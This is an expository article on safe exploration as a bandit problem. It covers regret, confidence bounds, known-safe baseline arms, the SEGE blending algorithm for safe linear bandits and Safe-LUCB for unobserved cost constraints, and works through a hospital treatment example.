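# Safe exploration as a bandit problem with known-safe and unknown-safe actions

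## Bandits, safety thresholds and what the learner does not know

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. A learner has a fixed set of options, called arms or actions. In each round it picks one, receives a noisy reward, and learns nothing about the rewards the other arms would have given. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of identical-looking slot machines with different payouts. In safe exploration, some arms may also be harmful, and the learner does not know which. It has to find a good arm while playing the harmful ones rarely or never. In many versions, it starts with one or a few arms that it knows to be safe.

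The problem has no standard formulation. Existing versions differ in what the learner knows at the start, how they define safety, and how often the learner may take an unsafe action.

The question comes partly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and seeing what follows. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) describes the "safe exploration problem" as training such a program when some situations are unsafe, such as a robot ending up in a ditch or an embarrassing email going to the boss. It describes the problem as hardest when the program does not know at first where the unsafe situations are. The worry in AI safety is catastrophe, meaning harm that no later reward can repair. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives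 the example of a self-driving car, which cannot undo a crash by driving well afterwards.

Medicine is the other, older source. Slivkins's textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), gives the design of ethical medical trials as the original application of bandits, and papers on safe bandits often return to it. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, want to find the best of many drugs without breaking safety limits during the search. But Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, quote a 2015 remark that the bandit model "has yet to be applied to an actual clinical trial". They suggest that a safety guarantee for every patient might help, though their own evidence is a simulation.

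### Three treatments and a thousand patients

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, one after another, and gives each one of three treatments. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, so the mean reward of a treatment is its recovery rate. The hospital sets a safety threshold of 0.50 and regards any treatment with a lower recovery rate as unsafe.

| Treatment | True recovery rate | What the hospital knows before round 1 | In fact |
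|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | safe | safe |
| B | 0.75 | nothing | safe, and the best |
| C | 0.40 | nothing | unsafe |

Regret measures what the learner loses by not knowing the second column. It is the reward that the learner would have earned on average by always playing the best permitted arm, minus what the arms it did play earn on average. In symbols, with $\mu(a)$ for the mean of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the mean of the best permitted arm and $a_t$ for the arm played in round $t$,

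$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

If the first 100 patients split 70 to A, 20 to B and 10 to C, the regret is 70 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.35 = 14 recoveries. The hospital cannot compute this figure because it doesn't know the true recovery rates. People who analyse the algorithm use regret to measure its performance.

The hospital can compute confidence bounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives from Hoeffding's inequality that the average of $n$ independent rewards lies within

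$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. Take $\delta = 0.05$. If 14 of the first 20 patients on B recover, the average is 0.70 and the radius is 0.30, so B's rate lies somewhere between 0.40 and 1. That settles nothing. If 35 of the first 50 recover, the average is the same but the radius has shrunk to 0.19, and the lower confidence bound is 0.508. B has just cleared the threshold. The radius shrinks with the square root of $n$, so close calls are expensive: pinning a rate down to within 0.05 takes 738 patients.

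(There is a catch. The formula assumes that someone fixed $n$ in advance, whereas a bandit learner decides how often to play an arm by looking at the rewards so far. Slivkins repairs this with a wider radius, $\sqrt{2 \ln T / n}$, which holds for all arms and all rounds at once except with probability $2/T^2$. For 1,000 rounds and 50 pulls it comes to 0.53, far too wide to clear B. The worked figures here use the simpler formula.)

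### Why ordinary algorithms try everything

A learner that always plays A never learns about B, so standard algorithms try every arm. They differ mainly in how they divide trials among the arms. The simplest one in Slivkins's textbook plays each arm a fixed number of times and then always plays the one with the highest average reward. A better one, UCB1, plays each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. An arm is worth playing if it has done well or if the learner has rarely tried it, and either can give it a high upper bound.

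*Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an arm with no pulls an upper bound of plus infinity and a lower bound of minus infinity. A learner that chooses the arm with the highest upper bound will therefore play that arm first, while a learner restricted to arms whose lower bound meets the safety threshold will never play it.

At the hospital, UCB1 would give treatment C to one patient straight away and to more patients later. Rearranging the bound in Slivkins's analysis gives a maximum of $8 \ln T / \Delta^2$ pulls for an arm whose mean is $\Delta$ below the best, or about 450 for C over 1,000 patients. The proof is loose, and a real run would usually give C to fewer patients. But no algorithm can guarantee slower than logarithmic growth in $T$, so an algorithm with low regret and no safety rule has to keep trying C occasionally.

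None of this is a flaw if a bad pull does little harm. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) traces the habit of trying everything to the assumption that any error is recoverable. With rewards between 0 and 1, a single pull can lose at most 1, and a few hundred such losses have little effect on the average over a long run. Regret also does not depend on the safety threshold. A pull of C adds 0.35 to regret, and it would add the same amount if the hospital had set the threshold at 0.30.

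### Known-safe and unknown-safe

A known-safe action, such as treatment A, is one that the learner knows from the start meets the safety requirement. An unknown-safe action is one whose safety nobody has yet established. It may be safe or unsafe, and the term does not imply that either is more likely. Before the first round, B and C are both unknown-safe. B turns out to be safe and C does not, but the learner cannot tell them apart until it has evidence.

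In most of the models, an arm's safety is fixed and only the learner's evidence changes. In *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (2020), however, the learner knows the distribution from which the arms' values are drawn, and whether an action is safe depends on what the learner knows at that moment.

A violation is a round in which the chosen action's mean is on the wrong side of the threshold, whatever the outcome of that round. Giving a patient C is therefore a violation even if the patient recovers, while giving A is not, even if the patient fails to recover.

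Whether the requirement applies to each round or in total also matters. If 80 patients get A and 20 get C, the average recovery rate is 0.56. This satisfies a cumulative constraint, which applies to the total or average over many rounds, but it breaks a stagewise constraint, which every round must meet, 20 times. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) argue in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* that clinical trials call for safety in each round, which seems right given the 20 patients who got C.

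### What can be hidden

Usually the learner knows the safety threshold but not the arms' means. Khezeli and Bitar's learner fixes its threshold before the first round but does not know which arms meet it. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) has a constraint that depends on parameters the learner must estimate, so this learner also cannot list the safe actions at the start and has to act conservatively until it can.

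The learner may not know the threshold either. A hospital may insist that a new treatment do no worse than current practice without knowing exactly how well current practice does. Suppose it can only place the threshold between 0.45 and 0.55. B's lower bound must then clear 0.55, which takes 82 patients at an observed average of 0.70, compared with 47 for a threshold of exactly 0.50. An arm with a true rate of 0.52 could not be classified as safe or unsafe however many patients received it, because pulling the arm gives no information about the threshold. Most of the models avoid this problem by fixing the threshold in advance. Das, Azize and Basu come closer to it in *Safely Optimal*, which allows for safety and resource constraints that the learner may not know exactly beforehand. Each pull in their model returns a noisy reward and a noisy cost.

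The learner may also not know how risky each arm is. In Chen and colleagues' model, every arm has a reward distribution and a separate distribution of safety risk, and the threshold applies to the mean risk. For example, a treatment might cure three patients in four and damage the liver of one in ten. Counting recoveries will not reveal the liver damage, so the learner needs a second set of confidence bounds on the risk.

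The learner may not know whether harm has occurred. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), Castellano, Min and colleagues give the learner a damage signal of 0 or 1 after each pull. An arm that does damage one time in ten will show no damage in ten pulls about 35% of the time. They therefore count every pull of an unsafe arm as exposure, whether or not any damage shows. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) assumes that the learner can identify its catastrophic mistakes as they occur, but notes that this fails in some domains. After a car accident, for example, it may be hard to tell which earlier action caused it. Plaut and colleagues instead assume that the learner sees what a mentor would do when it asks but gets no other feedback on its choices, so it could do harm without finding out.

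### Two worlds that look the same

Without a further assumption, the learner cannot succeed. To prove this, we can set C aside and compare two worlds that differ only in B's recovery rate, which is 0.75 in the first and 0.40 in the second. Treatment A's recovery rate is 0.60 in both.

Until the first patient receives B, the hospital has seen results only from A, and those look the same in both worlds. Under any rule, randomised or not, the probability $p$ that the hospital ever tries B is therefore the same in both. In the second world, it commits a violation with probability $p$. In the first world, it stays with A throughout with probability $1-p$ and loses 0.15 × 1,000 = 150 recoveries. A rule that never commits a violation must have $p = 0$, so it loses all 150 recoveries in the first world, and this loss grows in proportion to the number of patients. Even if the hospital accepts a 5%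 chance of a violation, its expected regret in the first world is still at least 142 recoveries.

Confidence bounds do not help here because they need data from B. Having a known-safe arm, A, does not help either, because A is present in both worlds.

Liaw and Plaut call a starker form of this the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action has unlimited upside, the other has unlimited downside, and the learner can only guess which is which. They also prove a version about regret alone, with two equally likely worlds. In the first, acting earns 1 in every round. In the second, a single act loses an amount proportional to the number of rounds $T$. A learner that never acts does badly in the first world and one that ever acts does badly in the second, so expected regret grows linearly with $T$ either way. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) credits Hutter's 2005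 work with the earlier observation that traps rule out regret bounds in general environments.

The models avoid the argument's conclusion in different ways, each of which gives up one step of the argument. The bluntest is to allow some safety violations rather than none. Chen and colleagues' algorithms play unsafe arms, but the number of such plays grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Castellano and colleagues keep the expected exposure below a fixed limit however long the run lasts.

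Assuming that similar actions have similar outcomes removes the basis for a different step in the argument, the claim that the two worlds look alike before the first pull. Let A be a 10 mg dose and B a 12 mg dose of the same drug, and suppose the recovery rate cannot change by more than 0.02 per milligram. If A's rate is 0.60, B's is at least 0.56, which rules out the bad world without anyone having taken B. Slivkins distinguishes assumptions like this, under which an arm is informative only about nearby arms, from linear models, in which it can also be informative about distant ones. The guarantee depends on the assumption being true, and would fail for a drug that turns toxic at 11 mg.

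A learner can get information about B from outside advice without pulling it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) calls the problem "hopeless" for a learner that can only try actions directly, and lets the learner ask a mentor instead. The difficulty then is asking rarely enough that the mentor will tolerate it.

A known-safe action can also help if it has slack, the margin by which it clears the threshold. Treatment A has slack of 0.10. The learner can use this slack only if the safety requirement applies to something that combines A and B: an average over many rounds, a mixture of the two treatments, or a lottery over actions, meaning a probability distribution from which the learner draws its action. *Acting Optimistically in Choosing Safe Actions* describes a 2021 model by Pacchiano and others that uses a lottery. The model limits the lottery's mean cost,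 and the known-safe arm's slack makes room for untried arms in the draw. The arm drawn may still be unsafe. Khezeli and Bitar call the margin an "exploration budget" and consider only thresholds strictly below the level that the known-safe arm guarantees, since without slack the learner has no room to explore. Liaw and Plaut add that guarantees of this type usually require the learner to know the slack in advance, and worsen in inverse proportion to it.

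## A floor on expected reward, starting from one safe action

In the safe linear bandit of Khezeli and Bitar, the learner explores within a single round by using the gap between a known-safe action's expected reward and the floor. It mixes a small amount of a randomly chosen action into the safe one. If the amount is small enough, the expected reward stays at or above the floor even when the random action is very bad, and the learner still learns something about that action. After enough of these rounds, it can play actions that were too risky at the start.

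### The model

An arm here is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. In the medical version each number is the amount of one candidate treatment, so an arm is a combination of treatments. Playing arm $X_t$ in round $t$ gives the reward

$$Y_t = \langle X_t, \theta^* \rangle + \eta_t .$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. The reward vector $\theta^*$ holds the effectiveness of each treatment. It stays the same in every round and is unknown to the learner. The last term is noise with mean zero. The allowed arms fill an ellipsoid (a disk or ball, possibly stretched), and the learner knows an upper bound $S$ on the length of $\theta^*$.

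All arms share one reward vector, so pulling one arm gives information about others. The two-worlds argument, in which the hospital could learn about treatment B only by giving it to somebody, therefore doesn't apply to this model.

An arm $X_t$ is $(\delta, b)$-safe in round $t$ if

$$\Pr\left[\langle X_t, \theta^* \rangle < b\right] \le \delta .$$

Here $b$ is the safety threshold and $\delta$ is the maximum allowed probability of falling below it. Since $\theta^*$ is fixed, the probability comes from the noise in past rewards and the learner's random draws, which together determine the arm it picks.

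As in the hospital case, the floor applies to the expected reward $\langle X_t, \theta^* \rangle$, not to the observed reward $Y_t$. Khezeli and Bitar describe the constraint as a requirement on how a patient responds to the chosen treatment, but it bounds only the expected response. If the noise is large, a safe arm will often produce a bad outcome.

The learner also starts with a known-safe action, the baseline arm $X_0$, and a number $b_0$ such that $\langle X_0, \theta^* \rangle \ge b_0$. The threshold must satisfy $b < b_0$, and the difference $b_0 - b$ is the slack.

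### Estimating the reward vector

The algorithm, Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation (SEGE), begins each round by estimating $\theta^*$ from the arms and rewards so far. It uses regularised least squares, which picks the vector that best fits the past rewards, with a small penalty $\lambda$ on long vectors:

$$\hat\theta_t = V_t^{-1} \sum_{k=1}^{t} X_k Y_k, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{k=1}^{t} X_k X_k^\top .$$

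The matrix $V_t$ records how much the learner has explored in each direction. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(V_t)$, measures the information in the least-explored direction.

Around the estimate SEGE draws a confidence ellipsoid, the many-dimensional counterpart of the confidence bounds on a single recovery rate. It contains every vector $\theta$ with

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta_t - \theta)^\top V_t (\hat\theta_t - \theta)} \;\le\; r_t(\delta) = S\sqrt{\lambda} + \sigma_\eta \sqrt{d \ln(1/\delta) + d \ln(1 + tL^2/\lambda)} ,$$

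where $\sigma_\eta$ measures the size of the noise and $L$ is the length of the longest allowed arm. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in the others. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it contains $\theta^*$ in all rounds at once, so it avoids the catch in the simple Hoeffding formula. Such a result takes work because the data points are correlated, as *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011) explains.

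The lower confidence bound for an arm is the lowest expected reward that any vector in the ellipsoid would give it. This has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{LCB}_t(x) = \langle x, \hat\theta_{t-1} \rangle - r_t(\delta_t) \sqrt{x^\top V_{t-1}^{-1} x} .$$

If the learner has played an arm $n$ times and has no other relevant data, it subtracts about $r_t/\sqrt{n}$. Data from similar arms shrink this amount further.

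### Blending in a random action

When SEGE explores, it plays

$$X_t^{\mathrm{SE}} = (1-\rho)\, X_t^{\mathrm{S}} + \rho\, U_t ,$$

where $X_t^{\mathrm{S}}$ is a safe arm, $U_t$ is a random arm on the surface of the ellipsoid of allowed arms, and $\rho$ is the blending weight. At first the safe arm is the baseline. Later SEGE looks for the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, and if that bound reaches $b_0$ it blends with this arm instead. The new arm may well be better than the baseline, though this is not certain, because $b_0$ may understate what the baseline earns.

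The blend is safe if

$$\rho \le \bar\rho = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{b_0 - b}{2 S \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(H)}}\right\},$$

where $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(H)}$ is the longest radius of the ellipsoid of allowed arms. The proof takes a few lines. Write $\bar x$ for the centre of that ellipsoid. The expected reward of the blend is

$$\langle X_t^{\mathrm{S}}, \theta^* \rangle - \rho \langle X_t^{\mathrm{S}} - \bar x, \theta^* \rangle + \rho \langle U_t - \bar x, \theta^* \rangle .$$

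The first term is at least $b_0$. Both $X_t^{\mathrm{S}}$ and $U_t$ lie within the longest radius, $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(H)}$, of the centre, and $\theta^*$ has length at most $S$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality each of the other two terms lowers the total by at most $\rho S \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(H)}$. The blend's expected reward is therefore at least $b_0 - 2\rho S \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(H)}$. Setting this bound equal to $b$ and solving for $\rho$ gives the formula.

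The argument doesn't require $U_t$ to be safe, and it may even be the worst arm in the set. The blend is certain to be safe if the safe arm is the baseline, but if SEGE certified the safe arm from data, there is a small risk that the certificate is wrong and the blend could be unsafe.

### When the learner may be greedy

The greedy arm is the one that would be best if the current estimate were exactly right. SEGE plays it when two conditions hold, and otherwise it explores:

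$$\mathrm{LCB}_t(X_t^{\mathrm{greedy}}) \ge b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_{\min}(V_t) \ge c\sqrt{t} ,$$

with $c$ a constant that the user chooses. The first condition concerns safety. The second prevents the learner from settling down too early. A learner that kept playing almost the same arm would know a great deal about one direction and very little about the rest, and it might never notice that a better arm lay elsewhere.

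Bandit algorithms more often choose the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB1 does, than the greedy arm. In a linear bandit, finding the arm with the highest upper bound is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. The greedy arm has a simple formula, and a standard optimisation routine finds the arm with the highest lower bound in polynomial time.

### The two guarantees

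By the safety theorem, the arm SEGE plays in each round $t$ is $(\delta_t, b)$-safe. This follows almost immediately because a blend is safe by the argument above, and SEGE plays the greedy arm only when that arm's lower confidence bound is at or above the floor.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the risk levels. With $\delta_t = 0.05$ in every round, it would still allow an average of 50 violations in 1,000 rounds. Khezeli and Bitar use $\delta_t = 6\bar\delta/(\pi^2 t^2)$ with $\bar\delta = 0.1$ in their simulation. These risks add up to 0.1 over infinitely many rounds, so the chance of any violation is at most 10%.

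The second theorem bounds expected regret by $C\sqrt{T}\log T$ for some constant $C$, provided the risk levels do not shrink faster than $e^{-K\sqrt{t}}$ for some constant $K$. If the learner required near-certainty too quickly, it would keep failing its own safety check. No algorithm for linear bandits can do better than order $\sqrt{T}$ in general, with or without a safety constraint, so the floor worsens the rate by at most a logarithmic factor, though its effect on $C$ can be much larger.

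The proof bounds the regret from greedy and exploration rounds separately. In greedy rounds, regret is proportional to the square of the estimation error because the surface of the set of allowed arms is curved. On a disk of radius 1 with a reward vector of length 1, aiming 10 degrees off the best direction adds 0.015 regret per round, and aiming 20 degrees off adds 0.06. Since $\lambda_{\min}(V_t)$ is at least $c\sqrt{t}$ in these rounds, the squared error is of order $\log t/\sqrt{t}$, which adds up to order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. The expected number of exploration rounds is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and each adds at most a fixed amount of regret.

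The exponent in $c\sqrt{t}$ comes from balancing these two losses. If SEGE required information to grow like $t^a$, it would need about $T^a$ rounds of exploration, and its greedy rounds would lose about $T^{1-a}$ in total. Setting $a = 1/2$ makes both losses grow like $\sqrt{T}$, and any other value makes one of them grow faster.

### A disk with one safe arm

The simulation is two-dimensional. The allowed arms form a disk of radius 1 centred at (1, 1), and the reward vector is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The learner uses $S = 1$. The baseline is (1.2, 1.9), with expected reward 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.9 × 0.8 = 2.24, and the threshold is 80% of that, $b = 1.792$. The slack is 0.448, so the largest permitted blending weight is 0.448 / 2 = 0.224. The best arm on the disk is (1.6, 1.8), with expected reward 2.40.

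To check the blending rule by hand, take the worst ingredient on the disk. This is the point opposite the best arm, (0.4, 0.2), with expected reward 0.40. Blending it with the baseline gives

$$0.776 \times 2.24 + 0.224 \times 0.40 = 1.828,$$

which clears the floor by 0.036. The formula is slightly cautious, because it allows for a baseline on the far edge of the disk. Here a weight of 0.243 would still have been safe.

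The noise has a standard deviation of 1, so we can also calculate how often a single reward falls below 1.792:

| Arm | Expected reward | Margin over the floor | Single rewards below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm, (1.6, 1.8) | 2.40 | 0.61 | 27% |
| Baseline, (1.2, 1.9) | 2.24 | 0.45 | 33% |
| Baseline blended with (1.8, 0.4), an average ingredient | 2.05 | 0.26 | 40% |
| Baseline blended with (0.4, 0.2), the worst ingredient | 1.83 | 0.04 | 49% |
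| The worst ingredient by itself | 0.40 | −1.39 | 92% |

The first four arms all meet the definition of safe, although only about a quarter of the disk does. If the learner played its random arms without blending them, about 63% of them would be violations.

Khezeli and Bitar ran the simulation 250 times, and SEGE's expected reward stayed above the floor in every run. They also plotted the set of arms that SEGE could certify as safe at seven points between round 250 and round 50,000. The set gradually spread outwards.

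This is slow for a problem with two unknown numbers, largely because the confidence radius $r_t$ is large. With the simulation's settings, it is about 7.7 at round 1,000. An arm with an estimated reward of 2.24 would then need about 300 plays, or equivalent data from similar arms, before its lower bound reached 1.792.

### The comparison with CLUCB

The simulation compares SEGE with Conservative Linear Upper Confidence Bound (CLUCB), from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016). CLUCB lets the learner's running total of expected reward fall only a fixed fraction behind the baseline's, so it may play a bad arm once its total is far enough above that limit. It was not designed to keep a per-round floor, and it broke the floor early in the simulation. SEGE, with the risk levels used here, satisfies both constraints.

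In exchange, SEGE has higher regret at the start. Khezeli and Bitar report that its regret initially grows faster than CLUCB's, and that this growth slows as greedy rounds become more frequent.

A rough calculation traces the early regret to SEGE's exploration. Each blend with the baseline adds on average $\rho^2/2$, or about 0.025, to SEGE's information in the least explored direction. The second condition for greedy play requires this information to reach $0.5\sqrt{t}$, which takes roughly 390 rounds, so SEGE explores until then. An average blend earns 2.05, which is 0.35 less than the best arm. The baseline earns only 0.16 less than the best arm, so for the first few hundred rounds SEGE does worse than it would by always playing the baseline.

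The set-up makes the problem easier than it looks. A reward vector of length 1 could give the baseline at most 2.247, and the baseline is known to earn at least 2.24, so the reward vector must point within about 5 degrees of the baseline's direction. A learner that used this fact could play (1.53, 1.85) from the first round, with a guaranteed expected reward of at least 2.34, and earn almost as much as the best arm. SEGE doesn't use it, because its ellipsoid comes from the regression alone. The runs still show that SEGE keeps its floor, but they are weak evidence about how fast a sensible learner could improve, and all 250 use the same reward vector and baseline.

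Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, tested SEGE more broadly, though they were comparing it with their own competing algorithms. They averaged over 100 runs with randomly drawn reward vectors and found that SEGE's regret varied widely across problems, while theirs varied little. Their algorithms use the same kind of floor, a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's reward, and the same kind of blend. The main change is to the second condition, which now requires information to grow only like $\log t$. For the rest of the exploration, they rely on two standard methods, Thompson sampling (which acts on a randomly perturbed estimate) and upper confidence bounds, both restricted to arms the learner has certified as safe.

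With this change, the bound on the number of blended rounds falls from order $\sqrt{T}$ to order $\log T$. The bound on total regret, which is $\sqrt{T}\log T$ for the upper-confidence version and slightly worse for Thompson sampling, does not improve. Another drawback is that the bound on blended rounds grows like $1/\alpha^4$, so halving $\alpha$ multiplies it by 16. In one example, the baseline earns 0.5 and the floor is 0.4. The blends earned about 0.475, and the expected reward stayed above the floor in all 3,000 rounds shown.

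Moradipari and colleagues also drop the assumption that the learner knows the baseline's expected reward. Their learner uses an upper confidence bound on that reward instead, which makes the floor stricter than necessary until the data improve. The bound on blended rounds worsens by a constant factor of order $(2-\alpha)^2$, which is less than 4. This would suit a hospital that knows the success rate of its current practice only roughly, although the hospital would still need a positive lower bound on that rate.

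### What the guarantee depends on

#### Blends must be available

The hospital's three treatments fit the model only if a doctor can give a patient 78% of A together with 22% of B, and the combination works as the formula predicts. Giving B to a randomly chosen 22% of patients is a lottery over actions and does not meet this condition, because each of those patients receives B undiluted.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) state in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* that a learner with unrelated arms cannot guarantee that every arm it pulls is safe with high probability. The reason is the same as in the two-worlds argument. For their own algorithm, which works with a cap on cost, it is enough that the set of actions is star-convex around the safe action, meaning that it contains the whole straight line from the safe action to any other action in the set. This is weaker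 than convexity because the set need not contain the line between two unsafe actions.

Some real choices fail even this test. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car at an intersection that can either drive slowly and let the traffic pass or accelerate hard and merge ahead of it. Anything in between risks a collision, so no line of allowed actions connects the two.

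Their solution, also for a cap on cost, is to start with small random variations on the safe action, which requires a small neighbourhood of allowed actions around it. The learner uses these variations to estimate the cost of all other actions before trying any that are further away. They prove a regret bound for this method, with an extra term that grows as the neighbourhood shrinks, and obtain sublinear regret in a simulated merging task. The learner therefore doesn't need long blends, but it has to judge hard acceleration from slight changes in slow driving, which works only if the linear model holds across that whole range.

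#### Rewards must be linear

Linearity matters just as much on the disk. The formula puts the worst blend's expected reward only 0.036 above the floor. If two drugs interact so that this blend does 0.05 worse than predicted, its expected reward is 1.78, and the learner violates the floor even though its calculations ruled that out. The stated probability $1-\delta$ doesn't protect against this because it accounts only for noise in the data, not for a mistaken model.

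Small doses make the error worse if harm sets in suddenly. A learner that has tried a drug only at 22% of full strength has no evidence about a toxic effect that begins at 60%. Its confidence ellipsoid will still shrink, and the greedy arm may be well above 60%.

#### The learner must know a bound on the reward vector

Without $S$, the learner cannot work out how bad the worst ingredient might be, however often it plays the baseline. For example, the reward vector (−0.825, 1.7), whose length is about 1.89, also gives the baseline exactly 2.24. Under this vector, a learner that wrongly assumed $S = 1$ would still use a blending weight of 0.224, and its worst blend would earn about 1.51, far below the floor.

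Overstating $S$ is safe but slows exploration. With $S = 2$ in the original simulation, the permitted weight falls to 0.112, and each blend provides a quarter as much information. The main term in the bound on the number of exploration rounds is proportional to $1/\rho^2$, so it quadruples. In a clinical setting, a trustworthy value of $S$ would probably have to come from earlier data on the same drugs.

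#### The slack must be positive

Less slack has the same effect on $\rho$ as a larger $S$. If the hospital raised the floor from 80% to 90% of the baseline's reward, the weight would again halve and the main term would again quadruple. With no slack, the weight is zero and the learner can only repeat the baseline.

The baseline's guaranteed reward $b_0$ must be positive too, at least for the regret bound. Khezeli and Bitar point out that any arm can formally serve as a baseline, because its expected reward cannot be lower than $-S$ times its length. But their proof of low regret divides by $b_0$ and requires it to be positive, so with this lower bound as $b_0$, only the safety theorem still holds. That theorem would also guarantee little. In the simulation, the guaranteed reward would be −2.25 and the floor would have to be lower still, whereas even the worst arm on the disk earns 0.40.

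Later papers apply the same approach in new settings. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends it to a network of learners, which falls back on a conservative action whenever it has explored too little or cannot certify any arm. Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, use it for many related tasks at once. Their learner begins with blends of each task's baseline and a random vector, then pools the data to find structure the tasks share. Pooling reduces the data needed for each task, but every task still needs its own baseline, with a reward the learner knows.

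## Safety measured by a separate cost

In SEGE's problem, the floor and the objective both apply to expected reward. If any arm meets the floor, the best arm does too, so the floor limits how the learner explores but not which arm it should eventually play. A cap on a second quantity, such as side effects, can permanently rule out the most rewarding arm.

Suppose the hospital keeps treatments A and B, replaces C with a new treatment D, and starts to record liver damage.

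| Treatment | Recovery rate | Rate of liver damage | With a floor of 0.50 on recovery | With a cap of 0.10 on liver damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.04 | safe | safe |
| B | 0.75 | 0.20 | safe, and the best | unsafe |
| D | 0.70 | 0.08 | safe | safe, and the best permitted |

With a cap on cost, low regret means little without a separate count of violations. Measured against D, each patient given B adds −0.05 to regret, so a hospital that gave B to all 1,000 patients would have a regret of −50 and 1,000 violations. With a floor on reward, an unsafe arm can't make regret negative because it always earns less than the best arm. With a cap on cost, better knowledge of the recovery rates only makes B look more attractive.

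### A cost that the learner never observes

In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis study a learner that sees its losses but not its costs. An action is again a vector $x$. Playing it produces a loss of $\langle x, \theta^* \rangle$ plus noise, which the learner wants to keep low, and the action is safe if

$$\langle Bx, \theta^* \rangle \le c .$$

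The learner knows the matrix $B$ and the cap $c$, but not the vector $\theta^*$. It never observes the left-hand side of the constraint, even with noise. However, the same unknown vector determines both the loss and the cost, so every observed loss is also evidence about safety. One motivating case is managing electricity demand, where the grid has limits that must hold in every round.

Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases. For the first $T'$ rounds, it draws random actions from the set where $\|Bx\| \le c/S$, where $S$ is a known upper bound on the length of $\theta^*$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every action in this set has a cost of at most $c$, whatever the direction of $\theta^*$. The set surrounds the zero action, which has zero cost and is therefore a known-safe action with slack $c$.

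In the second phase, Safe-LUCB certifies an action only if it meets the cap under every vector in the confidence ellipsoid, much as SEGE does. It then plays the certified action with the lowest best-case loss over the ellipsoid. As data come in, the certified set grows towards the true safe set.

How much reward the learner loses by being this cautious depends on how close the best safe action is to the cap. Suppose the learner can set a machine's dial to any $x$ between −1 and 1. The setting earns $\theta^* x$ and puts a strain of $\theta^* x$ on the machine, where $\theta^*$ is 1. The learner's estimate of $\theta^*$ is right, but it knows only that $\theta^*$ lies between $1-w$ and $1+w$.

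With a cap of 1.2 on strain, the best setting is $x = 1$, which has a strain of 1. Once $w$ falls to 0.2, the learner can certify this setting and loses no more reward through caution. With a cap of 0.5, the best safe setting is $x = 0.5$, where the strain is exactly at the cap. The learner can certify only settings up to $0.5/(1+w)$, which is 0.455 for $w = 0.1$ and 0.476 for $w = 0.05$, so it keeps losing reward roughly in proportion to its remaining uncertainty.

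Amani and colleagues call the distance from the best safe action to the cap the safety gap, $\Delta = c - \langle Bx^*, \theta^* \rangle$. (This is the slack of the optimum, whereas "slack" elsewhere in these models belongs to the known-safe action.) If $\Delta$ is positive and the learner knows it, a first phase whose length grows like $\log T/\Delta^2$ is long enough to certify the optimum. The regret then satisfies, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

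$$R_T \le 2T' + \beta_T \sqrt{8dN \ln\frac{2TL^2}{d\Lambda}} .$$

Here $N = T - T'$ is the number of rounds in the second phase, $\beta_T$ is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid, and $L$ is again the length of the longest action. $\Lambda = 2\lambda + \lambda_- T'$ grows with the information from the first phase. In it, $\lambda$ is the regression penalty and $\lambda_-$ measures how well the random actions cover the least-explored direction. The bound's first term accounts for the exploration phase, where the loss is at most 2 per round, and the second accounts for ordinary learning afterwards. With the shortest sufficient $T'$, the total is of order $\sqrt{T} \log T$.

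If $\Delta$ is zero or unknown, the bound has a third term for the reward that the learner gives up by staying inside its certified set:

$$\beta_T N \, \frac{\|B\| L}{c} \sqrt{\frac{8}{\Lambda}} .$$

This term shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{T'}$, while the regret from exploration grows in proportion to $T'$. Balancing $T'$ against $T/\sqrt{T'}$ gives a first phase of order $T^{2/3}$ rounds and a total regret of order $T^{2/3} \log T$. Over a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

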